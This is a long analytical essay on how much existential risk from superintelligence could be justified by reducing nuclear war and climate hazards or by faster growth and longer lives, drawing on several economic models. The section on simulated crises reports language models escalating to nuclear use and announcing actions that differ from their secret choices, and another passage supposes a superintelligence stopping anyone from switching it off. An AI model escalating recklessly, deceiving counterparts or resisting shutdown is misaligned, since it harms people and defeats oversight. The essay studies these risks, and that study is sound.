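In reply to comments, he concedes that even the worst nuclear war would leave survivors, but he worries about what they would build. If a major war came every 150 years and recovery took 1,000, humanity would be technologically advanced for only about 13% of the time. He expects the reality to be worse, with militarised dictatorships fighting frequent nuclear wars and eventually building AI as a weapon. He wants AI soon because he considers the democracies of 2023 the best version of humanity that could develop it.

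He gives no yearly probability of existential catastrophe, but the formulas show how high it would have to be for each of his two claims to hold. Suppose AI would carry a 10% risk today and would end the nuclear danger completely if it went well. Building AI would then reduce total risk over a century, compared with never building it, only if the existential hazard from nuclear war were at least 0.105% a year, about 100 times Ord's figure. Building it immediately instead of later, with safety progress of 10% a year, would be justified only if the hazard were at least 1.1% a year, over 1,000 times Ord's figure.

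One major war every 150 years is a rate of 0.67% a year. That rate would support the first claim if about one in six such wars permanently ended humanity's prospects. It would not support the second claim even if every such war did so, because the best course would still be to wait almost five years. Macias finds that, at his own war rate, immediate launch is best only if safety progress is below 6% a year.

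The model can also include his point about the survivors. Suppose humanity always recovers from a nuclear war, but the society that follows builds AI with a 50% chance of catastrophe. Each year of waiting then carries a 0.67% chance of replacing today's 10% risk with a 50% risk. The best wait is about 12 years, and the launch risk by then is about 3%. So a limited delay is still justified even with a high chance of war and much more reckless developers afterward, provided that safety researchers use the time well.

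Jackson Wagner, replying to Macias, found it believable that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war that would kill someone like him is 0.2% to 0.5% a year. Most such wars, however, would leave a civilisation that could recover. He also noted that the same argument could also favour waiting, since AI might be more likely than nuclear war to cause an early death over the next thirty years. He would accept an extra decade of nuclear danger in exchange for a decade of safety research, though he thought an indefinite pause would eventually fail.

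Macias also argues that nuclear war could explain why nobody has seen alien civilisations, but AI could not, because an AI system that destroyed its makers would still exist and could spread. Wagner answers that nobody would see such systems coming if they expanded at a large fraction of the speed of light. Neither explanation helps much in estimating the yearly chance of war on Earth.

### What if the hazard changes?

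Binder's formula also works for a hazard that changes over time, as long as *d* is the hazard at launch. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.036% a year, the figure that includes engineered pandemics, and doubles every ten years as biological tools spread. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is about 20 years, down from 33 with a constant hazard.

A falling hazard has the opposite effect, and can make never building AI the safest choice. If Binder's hazard of 0.1% a year fell by 2% each year, the total danger over the entire future would be about 5%. An AI risk above 5% would then never be worth taking for the sake of survival.

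Economic growth could raise or lower existential risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that once a dangerous technology exists, further development can lower the risk, both by producing solutions and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. They call the second effect a Kuznets curve, after the idea that some harms rise early in economic growth and then decline. They object to models that treat a society as perfectly safe once it stops developing technology. The rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

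In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. This argument applies to acceleration across all sectors and doesn't show that speeding up AI in particular is safe. They acknowledge that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself a direct source of danger. Their argument is a stronger objection to freezing all technology than to delaying superintelligence while vaccines, clean energy and disease monitoring continue to improve.

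### What if time does not make AI safer?

The length of the wait depends most on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. This rate is the central uncertainty in Gan's model of the months when AI is already doing much of AI research. In his main scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger from AI, or about 64% over a year. Binder assumes far slower progress. At Gan's rate, the 62-year wait would fall to about eight years.

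Gan chose his figure so that a year's pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same approach and finds that different judgements about the pause give figures between 6% and 11.7% a month. All these figures depend on the forecasters being right, so they are not independent evidence that such safety progress is possible.

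A ban on building stronger models could slow the safety research it was meant to help, because researchers can learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones. A long delay also adds risk because computers keep getting cheaper. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that many small groups could eventually afford to build superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. In the paper's model, this would make the transition risk rise with time, and once it starts rising, waiting has no benefit.

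Research may also be unable to remove all of the risk. Suppose it can reduce half of today's 10% risk by 10% a year, but the other half is permanent. At Binder's hazard, the best wait is then about 17 years, and the risk at launch is 5.9%, instead of 1% if none of the risk were permanent. With nuclear war and climate change alone, the formula still gives a best wait of about 56 years, but the risk at launch is just over 5%. For anyone planning over a century, that is much worse than the 0.2% risk of never launching.

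AI systems that already exist also pose a danger while the world waits. In Gan's scenario, a highly capable model that people keep using without improving it starts with a hazard of about 0.24% a month, or 2.8% a year, which is about 1,400 times the combined hazard from nuclear war and climate change on Ord's figures. He finds that a pause helps only if the knowledge gained each month, multiplied by the danger still to come, exceeds the current model's monthly hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only prolongs exposure to that hazard. Late in the process, when the current model is already very dangerous and little danger remains ahead, a pause can increase the risk even if research is productive. By then, AI is the main hazard of waiting, so nuclear war hardly affects the decision.

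### What if success leaves other dangers?

An aligned superintelligence might not end every other danger, because people might refuse its advice or governments might limit what it can do. If it removes only a fraction *f* of the hazard, the launch threshold becomes *fd* / (*s* + *fd*). When safety progress is fast, halving *f* roughly halves the risk worth accepting. How large *f* might be for nuclear war and climate change is a separate question, and *f* could be negative.

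The argument weakens further if advanced AI creates a lasting danger after launch. If AI ended all the risk from nuclear war and climate change but added a permanent hazard of 0.002% a year, it would not improve the chance of survival, so there would be no benefit to offset the transition risk. The yearly hazard in Jones's model is 1%, which is 500 times as high.

### Who decides when to launch?

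Binder's model describes what would be best for humanity if someone could choose for everyone. In practice, a developer that waits may lose its lead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk from AI depends on technology but also on market structure, resources and institutions, because these affect how developers trade speed against safety.

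Competition can make launching look sensible even when the background risk from nuclear war and climate change is tiny. Suppose a developer's system carries a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and there is a 20% chance each year that a rival first launches a system with a 20% risk. Waiting a year lowers the developer's own risk by about one point, but the chance of the rival's launch adds about two. The developer does better to launch now, even if the background risk is zero. Both would be safer if they could agree to wait.

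The waits in Binder's model last decades, while a leading developer may be only months ahead of its rivals. In one simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it, and the probability of catastrophe is still 29%. A mutual three-year pause lowers it to 2.3%. How much such a short delay helps or harms depends on the hazard, the rate of safety progress, and other factors such as whether each side can check that the other has stopped.

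A government may also face a much higher hazard than humanity does, because a nuclear war could destroy its country while most of the world survived. Binder points out that such a government would rationally accept a greater risk from AI. If it put the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, with safety progress of 10%, it would launch the AI once the transition risk fell to 9.1%. At the 0.1% hazard for humanity, the threshold is about 1%. The government would therefore impose most of the extra danger on people in other countries, who would gain much less protection.

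Binder infers that sharing a safety technique could increase existential risk by making a threatened government willing to launch advanced AI. Suppose the technique cuts the transition risk from 12% to 8%. The government launches at once, although the rest of the world would prefer to wait until the risk falls to 1%. Without the technique, it would have launched about three years later, at a risk of 9.1%. Sharing the technique therefore makes the outcome worse only if something better would have happened during those three years, such as a treaty or the launch of a safer system by another developer.

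## Would advanced AI lower or raise the risks of nuclear war and climate change?

The survival benefit of launching superintelligence depends on *f*, the fraction of the other hazards that it would remove. Nobody has measured *f* for nuclear war or climate change, but advocates tend to assume that it is large. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from nearly limitless intelligence (Elsayed-Ali, 2025). Yet AI could either raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. It would probably lower the risk from climate change, but much of that benefit doesn't require superintelligence.

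### False alarms and faster decisions

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. AI that combined satellite, radar and intelligence data might catch such errors sooner and give leaders more time to think.

If AI makes false alarms of nuclear attack rarer, how much this lowers the risk of war depends on how leaders treat the alarms that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on any given day the chance of a real attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. An alarm is then about 99% likely to be false. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about 91% of alarms are still false. The risk of war by mistake is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that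 a leader launches in response to one. Leaders will put more trust in a system with a better record, and if they become more than ten times as likely to launch on its warning, the risk rises. Developers also have no real nuclear missile attacks to train the system on, so they would have to rely on simulations.

AI can save time, but it may also reduce the time available for decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites earlier work arguing that AI could destabilise deterrence in this way and by making the reasoning behind decisions harder to follow. He also cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat is more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less power to call it off. This added credibility gives governments a reason to automate.

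*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader with a few minutes to decide and a single machine-written recommendation has less control than such a pledge suggests.

### Finding hidden weapons

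Software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images could help inspectors count them, which would make it harder to cheat on a treaty. It could also help an enemy destroy them, which could weaken nuclear deterrence, because deterrence requires each side to believe that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back.

Suppose a country hides 100 missiles, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, about ten survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.003%. If the attacker's success rate rises to 99%, the average falls to one, and the chance that none survives rises to 37%. A fairly small technical improvement could therefore make a hopeless attack tempting. This calculation assumes that the fate of each missile is independent of the others. An attacker who broke into the command network might do better, while a defender could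 use AI to move missiles less predictably or build convincing decoys.

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike may build more of them, keep them on higher alert, or plan to launch as soon as it receives warning of an attack. These responses make accidental war more likely, even if a first strike would have failed.

Verification can avoid some of this problem because inspectors don't need fresh information. A week-old count still exposes cheating, but it is nearly useless for hitting a missile that moves every day. However, the main obstacle to arms control is often political. Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals in 2023 because of the conflict over Ukraine, not because of any inability to count warheads. AI might find compromises that negotiators have overlooked, but it would help less where both sides can see a good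 deal and neither trusts the other to keep it.

### War over the AI race

If one country seemed about to build a system that could find every submarine or disable every missile, its rivals might expect to lose their nuclear deterrent for good. They would have a reason to act first, perhaps by sabotaging data centres and then by bombing them. A mistaken belief that the country was close would give them the same reason. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that data centres have already become targets in conflict zones, though it does not connect those attacks with a race for superintelligence.

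The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, while Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The leading AI powers could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither China nor Iraq could do at the time, so an attack on one of them should be less likely but far more dangerous.

### What a peacekeeping superintelligence would need

Macias hopes for a superintelligence that would propose better political solutions than people can. If governments remain free to ignore it, the danger persists whenever a leader rejects good advice.

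To keep the peace against a leader's wishes, the AI system would need to detect preparations for war in all nine nuclear-armed states. It would have to disable or intercept these states' warheads, which number more than 12,000, or coerce the people who control them. It would also have to stop anyone from switching it off or building a rival system.

That is more military power than any government has ever had. Whoever controlled the system could use it to rule the world permanently, and the system could do the same if its goals were wrong. An *f* close to 1 for nuclear war therefore requires the kind of power that makes a failed launch catastrophic. The states the system was about to disarm would also have the reason to attack described above.

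Governments might instead agree to share control of a system with one narrow task, such as intercepting missiles. This would reduce the danger of tyranny. But governments that trusted each other enough to do this could probably also agree to deep cuts in their arsenals. Superintelligence would mainly add reliable enforcement, which disarmament agreements have usually lacked.

### Language models in simulated crises

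The available experiments test a more modest role, with existing language models advising or standing in for leaders. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

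At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times the simulation's random accidents turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

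Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

The rules of the game explain part of the result. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A model that treated nuclear weapons as unusable would usually have lost. Some players also read in their scenarios that their opportunity might never return, so the talk of striking before the balance shifted is weak evidence about a real race for AI. The sample of 21 games is also too small to estimate rates precisely.

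Jensen and colleagues removed the scoring and asked eight models for recommendations in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording, and gave each model every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its escalation answers, but 8% to 23% of those answers, depending on the model, recommended at least a nuclear threat.

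A 2% rate per answer is less reassuring over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include it.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies. Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models did. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format left out conditional deals, which models sometimes proposed when they could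 reject all the options.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a fictional country on a final move against an opponent that could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. In a version where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason entirely in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%.

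GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time in the English version of that scenario, though they almost never recommended nuclear use in tests by Jensen and colleagues. A model's restraint in one test is therefore poor evidence of restraint in another, which is a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions. It also means the experiments give no usable estimate of how often AI advisers would cause a nuclear war. We can also learn very little from them about a superintelligence, which might understand the situation far better and have quite different goals.

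### How much could AI cut emissions?

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few detailed estimates of how AI could affect the climate. It estimates that AI could cut yearly greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035, compared with a scenario based on announced climate pledges. That is 12% to 20% of the 2023 emissions of the three sectors studied.

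| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Yearly cut by 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Better grid management gets up to 20% more use from solar and wind plants | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared journeys, cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

The team rated each technology for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, and judged how much AI would improve the ratings. It then converted the ratings into market shares, based on how similar technologies had grown. The team therefore assumed, rather than found, that AI can make alternative proteins taste better. In the most optimistic case, more than half of the total emissions cut comes from people eating less meat and dairy. If diets didn't change, the total cut would be about 2.3 billion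 tonnes.

The estimate could be too low because it covers only part of the economy. But it could also be too high, because it leaves out AI's effect on polluting activities, such as finding and extracting oil, and rebound effects, where greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it.

These omissions are common. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026), a review of 1,291 studies, found that 82% of the environmental studies were positive about AI, but that only 11% considered wider effects such as rebound. Of the studies that did, 53% were positive, compared with 92% of those about specific applications. Many of the studies about specific applications describe tools designed to help the environment, so their favourable results are unsurprising.

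Even the full saving would lower temperatures only modestly. The IPCC's central estimate is that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming. Cutting 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year from 2035 to 2100 would therefore avoid roughly 0.1 to 0.2°C, though the estimate is imprecise because some of the savings are methane. That reduction would be well worth having but would do little about the worst climate outcomes.

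### What data centres add

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. The agency expects them to use 950 in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. That forecast has barely changed from the 945 in the IEA's earlier *Energy demand from AI*, because shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections are holding back a boom in investment. The local effect can be much larger. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of the growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

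The agency projects that emissions from data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from the electricity sector. That total is about a ninth of Stern's lower estimate of the savings. Stern's team allowed for a larger increase, of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. The energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query, so projections beyond 2030 are uncertain.

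AI could raise energy demand more through economic growth than through data centres. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of final energy consumption by then, if companies overcome obstacles such as a lack of digital skills. The two effects could roughly cancel out. The agency considers energy policy and technology much more important than AI's effect on growth.

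### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a much-quoted argument for putting AI first. He was speaking on 1 October 2024 at a conference held by a think tank he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", so he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI and still have the problem, according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*.

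He has a point about the size of the stakes. If data centres emit 350 million tonnes a year and AI has at least an 11% chance of saving 3.2 billion tonnes, the expected savings cover the emissions. Shutting down data centres would also leave nearly all of the world's emissions untouched. But the savings Stern estimates come from using AI in power grids, food and transport. Most AI serves other purposes, and society could limit the energy used to generate videos without giving up better grid management.

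Schmidt's reason for expecting failure also weakens his bet. If the world isn't organised to deploy the clean technology it already has, it may not deploy new inventions either. In the IEA's net-zero roadmap, between about a third and almost half of the cuts needed by 2050 depend on technologies not yet on the market, depending on the edition. The rest could come from technologies already on sale. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023, according to Stern and colleagues. Better solar cells alone would not fix that, though AI might help a little by giving investors better estimates of risk.

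In Schmidt's defence, invention can remove political obstacles. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, and governments with little interest in the climate bought them because they were cheap. A superintelligence might similarly lower the price of low-carbon steel, cement and aviation fuel, but people would still have to replace power stations and factories built to last for decades.

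If that outcome arrived late, relying on it would mean more warming and more carbon to remove. Current emissions of about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year add roughly 0.2°C of warming each decade. Removing a decade's emissions, 400 billion tonnes, would cost $40 trillion even at an optimistic $100 a tonne, and governments would have to agree on who paid. Conserving energy and cutting emissions now would limit the damage if the outcome never arrived, and would leave less carbon to remove if it did. Schmidt's argument is a reason not to shut down AI for the sake of the climate, but it does not justify relaxing other climate policies.

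### What needs superintelligence?

Stern's team considered only current AI, so the world could cut emissions by the estimated 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes without ever building superintelligence. Those cuts are therefore not a reason to accept its dangers. The same is true of software that forecasts floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries or proposes new materials for batteries. Better missile warning and treaty verification probably don't need superintelligence either.

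Some benefits might require advanced general AI, such as removing carbon at a tiny fraction of today's cost, safely controlling how much sunlight reaches the Earth, and enforcing peace among nuclear powers. The line between specialised and general systems isn't sharp, because both use the same chips and researchers, and scientists increasingly use general models in their work. A badly designed pause could therefore slow the development of both kinds of system.

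Effects at different stages also belong in different parts of the calculation.

| Stage | Nuclear war | Climate change | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Existing AI improves or degrades warning and advice | Specialised AI cuts emissions, while data centres and growth add some | Background hazard |
| During the transition | Rivals may attack to prevent a launch | Little changes in a few years | Transition risk |
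| After a successful launch | Superintelligence may enforce peace, or give one side a decisive advantage | Clean energy and carbon removal may become very cheap | *f* |

### From mechanisms to the break-even risk

Ord gave nuclear war and climate change equal probabilities, so on his figures their combined *f* is the average of the two separate fractions. The table below uses the century-long comparison between building superintelligence now and never building it. The changes in hazard due to superintelligence are invented.

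| Nuclear hazard | Climate hazard | Combined *f* | Break-even AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | Ends | 1 | 0.2% |
| Falls by half | Falls by a fifth | 0.35 | 0.07% |
| Stays the same | Falls by a fifth | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| Rises by a fifth | Falls by a fifth | 0 | 0% |
| Doubles | Falls by a fifth | −0.4 | None |

In the last row, launching AI would add 0.08 percentage points to the danger over the century even if AI itself posed no risk. When *f* is zero or negative, nuclear war and climate change give no reason to launch, however long the world waits and however safe AI becomes.

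If specialised AI could deliver the climate benefit alone, the break-even risk in the second row would fall from 0.07% to 0.05%. But existing AI could also strengthen the case for launching a superintelligence. If military use of existing AI doubled the nuclear hazard, a superintelligence that ended both the nuclear and climate hazards would justify a risk of 0.3% instead of 0.2%. Governments could, however, get much of that safety by keeping AI out of nuclear command, without taking the larger risk.

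The risk of a nuclear war over the AI race would also use up some of this small margin. The superforecasters' medians imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would cause extinction. At that rate, a 5% chance of nuclear war during the transition would add about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, which is half of the largest break-even figure in the table. An 11% chance would add enough risk to equal that figure.

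Suppose superintelligence also halved the risk from engineered pandemics. The break-even risk would be 1.9% if superintelligence ended nuclear war and climate change as well, and 1.6% if it doubled the nuclear hazard and cut the climate hazard by a fifth. Most of the case for launching would then depend on pandemics.

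## How much AI risk would faster growth and longer lives justify?

Counting higher incomes and longer lives as well as survival can greatly raise the break-even risk. The best-known estimates range from 0.28% to 97%. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer, how highly people value staying alive, and how much longer AI would let them live.

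### A price for a year of life

Economists compare gains in wealth with risks of death using the value of a statistical life, the amount governments will spend to prevent one expected death. In the United States it is about $10 million. A safety measure that lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people prevents one expected death, so the government should be willing to pay up to $10 per person for it.

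A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, worth about $10 million in total, or about $250,000 per year. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts average consumption at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using AI for another year raises all later consumption by a fraction *g*, but it also brings a probability *δ* of losing future years that are each worth *v* years of consumption. Society should keep using AI while *g* is larger than *δv*, and stop when

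*v* = *g* / *δ*.

As people grow richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. A society that is willing to take the risk at first will eventually become rich enough to stop taking it.

Suppose AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so that society should stop when *v* reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and *v* rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. Raising *v* from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, or 40 years of growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is one in three, as mentioned earlier.

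Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion, or gamma, of 1. At higher gammas, extra consumption loses value faster, so *v* reaches the limit much sooner. The table applies Jones's rule to several yearly risks, all with 10% growth. Each cell gives the number of years society should use AI and the total risk of extinction.

| Yearly risk | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% | 5.7 years, 2.8% |
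| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 9.5% | 0.9 years, 1.4% | 0.5 years, 0.7% |
| 2% | Never use it | Never use it | Never use it |

At a yearly risk of 2%, *g* / *δ* is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the gamble is bad at any level of risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the same utility function implies that people would accept about a 50% chance of extinction to consume 1.2 million times as much as they do today, which is a good reason to doubt that it describes anyone's preferences at such extremes.

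Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration. His model also assumes that people can switch AI off whenever they choose, keep the wealth it produced, and face no further danger from it.

### What is unlimited wealth worth?

When gamma is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much a person consumes. When gamma is 2, each doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to that ceiling. If a year of life is currently worth six years of consumption, the ceiling is only a sixth above an average American's present well-being when gamma is 2, and a twelfth above it when gamma is 3. Someone with those preferences would be foolish to risk much for any amount of wealth.

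Jones's second model applies this to a transition risk, where AI either kills everyone at launch or is safe. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the break-even risk in each case.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
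|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Longer lives matter far more than wealth once gamma reaches 2. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as existential risk, so its value does not shrink as people get richer. His planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and half of that is due to mortality. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes a future in which humanity survives worth about a third more. At gamma 2, that gain would justify an existential risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%.

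The size of the medical benefit is an assumption, however. If AI cut mortality by a tenth instead of a half, the break-even risk at gamma 2 with fast growth would be 9.7%. The figure of 25% to 30% is based on the assumptions that AI would double life expectancy to 200 years and that people could not get the same treatments without taking the risk.

Poor people have more reason than rich people to accept extinction risk in these models. At gamma 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the US average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. In exchange for 10% growth, the first person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, and the second up to 0.8%. This assumes that both would share in the growth, which a poor person might reasonably doubt.

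If the planner cares more about the distant future, the break-even risk falls when AI only speeds up growth, but rises when AI also lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the case of infinite consumption at gamma 2. Without any medical benefit, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more value. If AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which means lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of at most 50%.

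He also concedes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk.

### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much risk a benevolent planner would take for faster growth, and their answer is much stricter. The planner can keep the present growth rate of 1.75% or let AI take over the economy, which raises growth to 30% but may kill everyone immediately. With a gamma of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts the gamble only if the risk is below 0.28% (misprinted in one sentence of the paper as 0.0028%). The limit rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with a gamma of 2.

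Growiec and Prettner's limit is lower than Jones's mainly because they place a much higher value on life. Their 30% growth should otherwise justify a higher limit than his 10%, at least at similar levels of risk aversion. In their model, life has no value at subsistence level and becomes more valuable as consumption rises above it. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is roughly the ratio you would get by measuring consumption in dollars and setting subsistence at one dollar a year.

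When gamma is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, one year of life is then worth about $17 million, while US agencies value an entire remaining life at about $10 million. The table shows how the 0.28% limit changes when only this assumption changes.

| Assumption about the value of life | Year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even risk |
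|---|---|---|
| People today consume 47,000 times subsistence | 430 | 0.28% |
| People today consume 50 times subsistence | 12 | 9% |
| Jones's value | 6 | 16% |

The figure of 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that growth cannot justify more than a tiny risk. Growiec and Prettner tested many growth rates, discount rates and levels of risk aversion, but those tests do not show how the result depends on the starting level of consumption. Their qualitative finding that the tolerable risk falls steeply as gamma rises above 1 is more robust, and it agrees with Jones's.

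They also consider a delayed disaster, in which AI is certain to cause extinction eventually. Their planner would still use AI if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover, or about 63 years with Jones's value of life. In their main case, the planner would refuse AI altogether if the yearly danger kept rising as the economy grew.

The two models also differ over longer lives. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might reduce other dangers, for example by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, which would favour building it. They consider this benefit small because the yearly risk of extinction from those dangers is tiny compared with the risk from misaligned AI. Their comparison covers only extinction risks, whereas Jones gets his limits of 25% to 30% from preventing ordinary deaths, which far outnumber the expected yearly deaths from extinction by nuclear war.

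Neither model specifies who chooses gamma. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company heads may decide how much risk to accept, and that they may be unusually willing to gamble. A leader with logarithmic utility would accept risks that most of the public would consider reckless.

### How much should society spend on safety?

If AI is going to be built anyway, the same value of life can be used to estimate how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by calculating that, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

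The main example assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2% and a wide range of values for the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

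In the model, optimal spending is zero when the risk is small or very hard to reduce. In the main example, this happens below a risk of about 0.24%. That cut-off depends on a rather pessimistic assumption about the first dollars spent, that 1% of a year's US output (about $285 billion) would remove only about 0.7% of the removable risk. The world currently spends very little on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020, so the next few billion could well do more good than they would in the model. In some of the simulations where optimal spending is zero, it should probably be slightly above zero.

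Growiec and Prettner calculate how much people would give up to eliminate the risk completely. With logarithmic utility and 30% annual growth, people would sacrifice 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that growth rate they would regain their original standard of living in about seven years. But the result assumes that safety work can eliminate the risk, which nobody has shown.

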